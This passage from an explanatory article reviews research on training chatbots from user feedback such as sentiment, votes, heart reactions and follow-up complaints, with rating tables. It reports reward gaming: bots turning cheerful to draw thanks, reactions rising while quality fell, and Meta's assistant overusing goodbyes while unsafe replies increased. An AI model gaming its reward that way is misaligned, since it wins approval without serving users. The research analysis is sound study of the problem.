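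Cheerfulness may have been a milder form of gaming the sentiment score. In one example from 2020, a penalized bot wished the user a great day, and the user thanked it for being sweet. The bot answered, "so, i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people". Such friendliness can earn a thank-you, which raises the score even when the conversation has little substance.

### Human ratings below those of the original bot

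For the 2020 evaluation, 80 Mechanical Turk workers chatted with the bots for at least six turns each. They rated quality, fluency, variety, relevance and empathy from 1 to 7, so totals can range from 5 to 35. The study also tested a rival offline method, batch-constrained Q-learning, which draws candidate words from the original language model and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Votes and users' reactions are in standard deviations from the average:

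| Bot | Total rating | Votes | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 ± 0.97 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with dropout estimate | 9.38 ± 1.31 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| KL penalty, ordinary Q-learning | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, soft Q-learning | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

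The penalized bots were clearly better than the plain one. Their lead over the rival method is less conclusive because Jaques and colleagues had to leave out one of its components, which works only with continuous actions, and they acknowledged that this component might be essential.

But people preferred the original language model to every bot trained on the log. It beat the better of the two penalized bots by 3.85 points, give or take about 2.5 points if the ratings are independent. Variety accounted for 1.40 points of that gap. Empathy fell by 0.80, even though the rewards were meant to encourage emotional understanding.

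The last column suggests metric gaming. Training was meant, in part, to make users react more positively, and the soft Q-learning bot got the most positive reactions, well above those for the original model. But its total rating was almost five points lower than the original's, so the conversations had not improved.

Jaques and colleagues blamed some of the loss on repetition. They suggested that, with so little data, the bots had settled on a narrow range of replies that had worked well in the log. On two standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, the same algorithm had done better than the policy that produced its data. The pole problem has only two actions and its reward is the actual goal, whereas a chatbot chooses from 20,000 words and has an imperfect reward. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the chatbots' worse results.

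The 2019 results were similar, but that paper mentions only in a footnote that the ratings did not improve on the original model's. The appendix to the 2020 paper gives the scores from 2019, which were 18.59 for the original model and 14.67 for the best bot trained on the combined reward.

Both studies also trained bots on one reward at a time, using the KL penalty:

| Reward | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 |
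|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| User's votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Questions by the bot | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
| Bot's own sentiment | – | 12.05 ± 1.91 |
| Avoiding repetition | – | 15.48 ± 1.97 |
| None (original model) | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |

Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit feedback works better than votes, which users rarely cast despite instructions to do so. The 2019 ratings give this some support, since sentiment scored 2.4 points higher than votes, with an uncertainty of about 2.2 points. But sentiment was the best of seven alternatives to votes, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

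The 2020 totals don't support the conclusion that sentiment was a better training signal than votes. The bot trained on votes scored 0.13 points higher than the one trained on sentiment, with an uncertainty of about 3 points either way. The highest-rated reward that year didn't depend on users and only discouraged the bot from repeating itself. Votes may well still have been too rare to provide a good training signal.

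Offline value learning has since had more success in conversations with a definite goal. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained agents for counselling and for persuading people to give to charity. Few of the logged conversations were successful, so they used a language model to review each one, suggest better replies and simulate how the conversation might have continued. The final policy multiplies a language model's probabilities by an exponential of the estimated value, much like $\pi^*$ above. In a user study, the agents did much better than existing ones. However, the rewards measured how well an agent achieved its goal, which is easier to define than what makes a chat good.

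### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's 2025 training on heart reactions also used a KL penalty, but its assistant still learned to say goodbye too often. A rough calculation shows why the penalty couldn't prevent this. "Bye" was already a normal output, like carbon in the molecule experiment. The strongest training on hearts made it about four times as common, which need not add more than about 0.017 to the KL divergence per message. Always starting with "where", as in the earlier example, would add 3.00.

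Han and colleagues found that replies changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship advice and casual companionship. The MIT bots had changed in much the same way, though Meta's model was about 900 times larger and learned from a different signal.

The reward estimator for hearts distinguished poorly between true and false replies. It also sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because users seldom gave them hearts. Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to correct this, but the share of unsafe replies still rose from 11.4% to between 12.7% and 12.8%. They suggested rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, so that an unnecessary "bye" would earn less reward.

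### Learning from follow-up messages

Users react far more often in words than with hearts. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 conversations with language models and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Using these messages largely solves the problem of users seldom giving feedback, but the feedback still has to be recognized. The language model GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages the researchers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

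Praise was also a questionable reward, because requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a model for helping with something it should have refused.

Liu and colleagues then tried several ways of training on real conversations. One raised the probability of praised replies and lowered that of criticized ones. The others used supervised training on new answers by GPT-4o-mini, written either from scratch or with the user's complaint as a guide. These are results for Vicuna, a model with 7 billion parameters, on two tests that used GPT-4 as the judge:

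| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praise and criticism | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| – guided by the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Learning from complaints improved scores on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but lowered them on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more precise. Liu and colleagues suggested that learning to guess unspoken wishes might make a model follow clear instructions less closely. Simply rewarding praise and discouraging criticism had little effect on one test and lowered the score on the other.

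In response to this study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that automatic judges overlook the value of user feedback. They first excluded personal requests, such as asking for a pasta recipe and later adding that it should be vegan. The remaining feedback, about 48% of the total, would apply to anyone asking the same question. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's comment and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

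When only the answer written with the comment fixed the problem, an automatic judge chose that answer 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. This is a serious flaw in the evaluation, but it doesn't explain all of the earlier results. Even when Liu and colleagues included the complaint in their reward model's input, the model ranked the answer guided by the complaint higher only 48% of the time, up from 19% without the complaint.

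The figures from real conversations are also uncertain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a problem had been fixed. Its agreement with human annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. They showed that comments help a model revise an answer, but they didn't train a model on the comments to test whether it would have a lasting effect.

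*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a user's follow-up message to identify which words in a reply were wrong. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether water is wet, gets something longer and complains. The method calculates the probability of each word in the original answer twice, with and without the complaint as context. Training discourages words that the complaint makes less likely and encourages those it makes more likely. Each word gets its own signal without anyone having to mark errors, whereas the MIT rewards gave one score to a whole reply.

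Most of this research still trains models offline. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements, measured separately for each user, from training on users' conversation histories and written comments. It used fixed data but argues that a model that kept learning from live conversations would gain much more. Learning live would let a model try replies that aren't in its logged data, but would also bring back the risk that led the MIT group to work offline.

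People also react without typing anything. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 workers as they read chatbot answers and used webcams to track where they looked. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%.
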